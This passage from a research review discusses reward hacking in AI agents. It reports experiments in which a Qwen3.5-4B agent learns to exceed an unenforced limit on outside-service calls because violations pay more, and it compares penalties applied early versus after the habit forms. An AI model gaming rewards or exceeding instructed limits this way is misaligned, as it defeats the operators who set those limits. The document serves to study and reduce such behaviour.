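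Hacking also disappeared when the model was restrained under the programmer prompt instead, but much of the accuracy gained from training was lost. Accuracy on the problems was 38.0 percent before training, 40.7 with this restraint, 44.2 with the regularizer and 45.4 with ordinary training. These figures varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, so the regularizer's advantage in accuracy is less certain than the effect on hacking.

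### Penalizing a habit that has already formed

Shen comes closest to directly testing a penalized proxy. The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that works through tasks with software tools. In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs either locally or by calling an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of calls it may make. The program does not enforce this limit. Extra calls finish more work, so the agent can earn more reward by breaking the limit than by staying within it.

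In some runs, Shen applied a penalty of 1 for any violation from the start. In others, Shen first trained the agent on the task reward alone until it usually broke the limit, then added the penalty.

| Training | Attempts that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 13 of 48 |
| Task reward only | 36 of 48 |
| Penalty from the start | 4 of 48 |
| Task reward only, in the experiment with a late penalty | 44 of 48 |
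| Task reward first, then the penalty | 34 of 48 |

After the early penalty, the agent broke the limit less often than it had before training. After the late penalty, it still broke the limit in 71 percent of attempts. Results on two related kinds of task were similar, with violations falling from 43 to 31 and from 46 to 35 out of 48. The comparison between early and late penalties is rough because the two experiments used different sets of tasks and may have differed in the amount of training, but the gap is very large.

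The penalty was probably large enough. In one of Shen's worked cases, the best lawful result earned 0.87 and a violation earned 0.91, so a penalty of 1 was far larger than the gap of 0.04. A better explanation may be the way advantages are calculated. With groups of eight attempts, a size Shen used, an agent that breaks the rules 44 times in 48 will do so in all eight attempts about half the time, and in those groups the penalty cancels out. A strong habit leaves few lawful attempts for training to reinforce, so longer training might have reduced the violations much further.

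Suppression did carry over to new tasks when the penalty had been there from the start. On 24 new tasks with differently worded or differently sized limits, the agent trained with the penalty made a profitable violation in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the agent trained on task reward alone and 10 for the untrained one. It made more calls to the outside service whenever the limit rose, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. On another kind of task, in which it had to renew reports and approvals after the rules changed, it finished without a violation 89 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the agent trained on task reward alone and 67 percent for the untrained one.

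The benefit was smaller in the opposite direction. Shen trained agents to repair and certify software, then gave each one 62 attempts at allocating a limited resource. The agent trained without a penalty broke the rules in 46 attempts, while the penalized agent and the untrained agent each broke them in 39. The penalty kept rule-breaking from spreading to this task but did not teach the agent general restraint.

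None of these experiments returns the agent to an environment where the shortcut was rewarded and never penalized. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a proxy goal into an agent in one setting, penalized it in another and tested it in the first. An experimenter could do this with existing materials by rewarding an agent for hacking under the programmer prompt until it hacks often, penalizing the hacking under a different prompt, and then restoring the programmer prompt with training switched off. Comparing this agent with a copy that received the same penalty under the programmer prompt would show how much the change of prompt mattered, and comparing it with a copy that was never penalized would show how much of the habit the penalty had removed.
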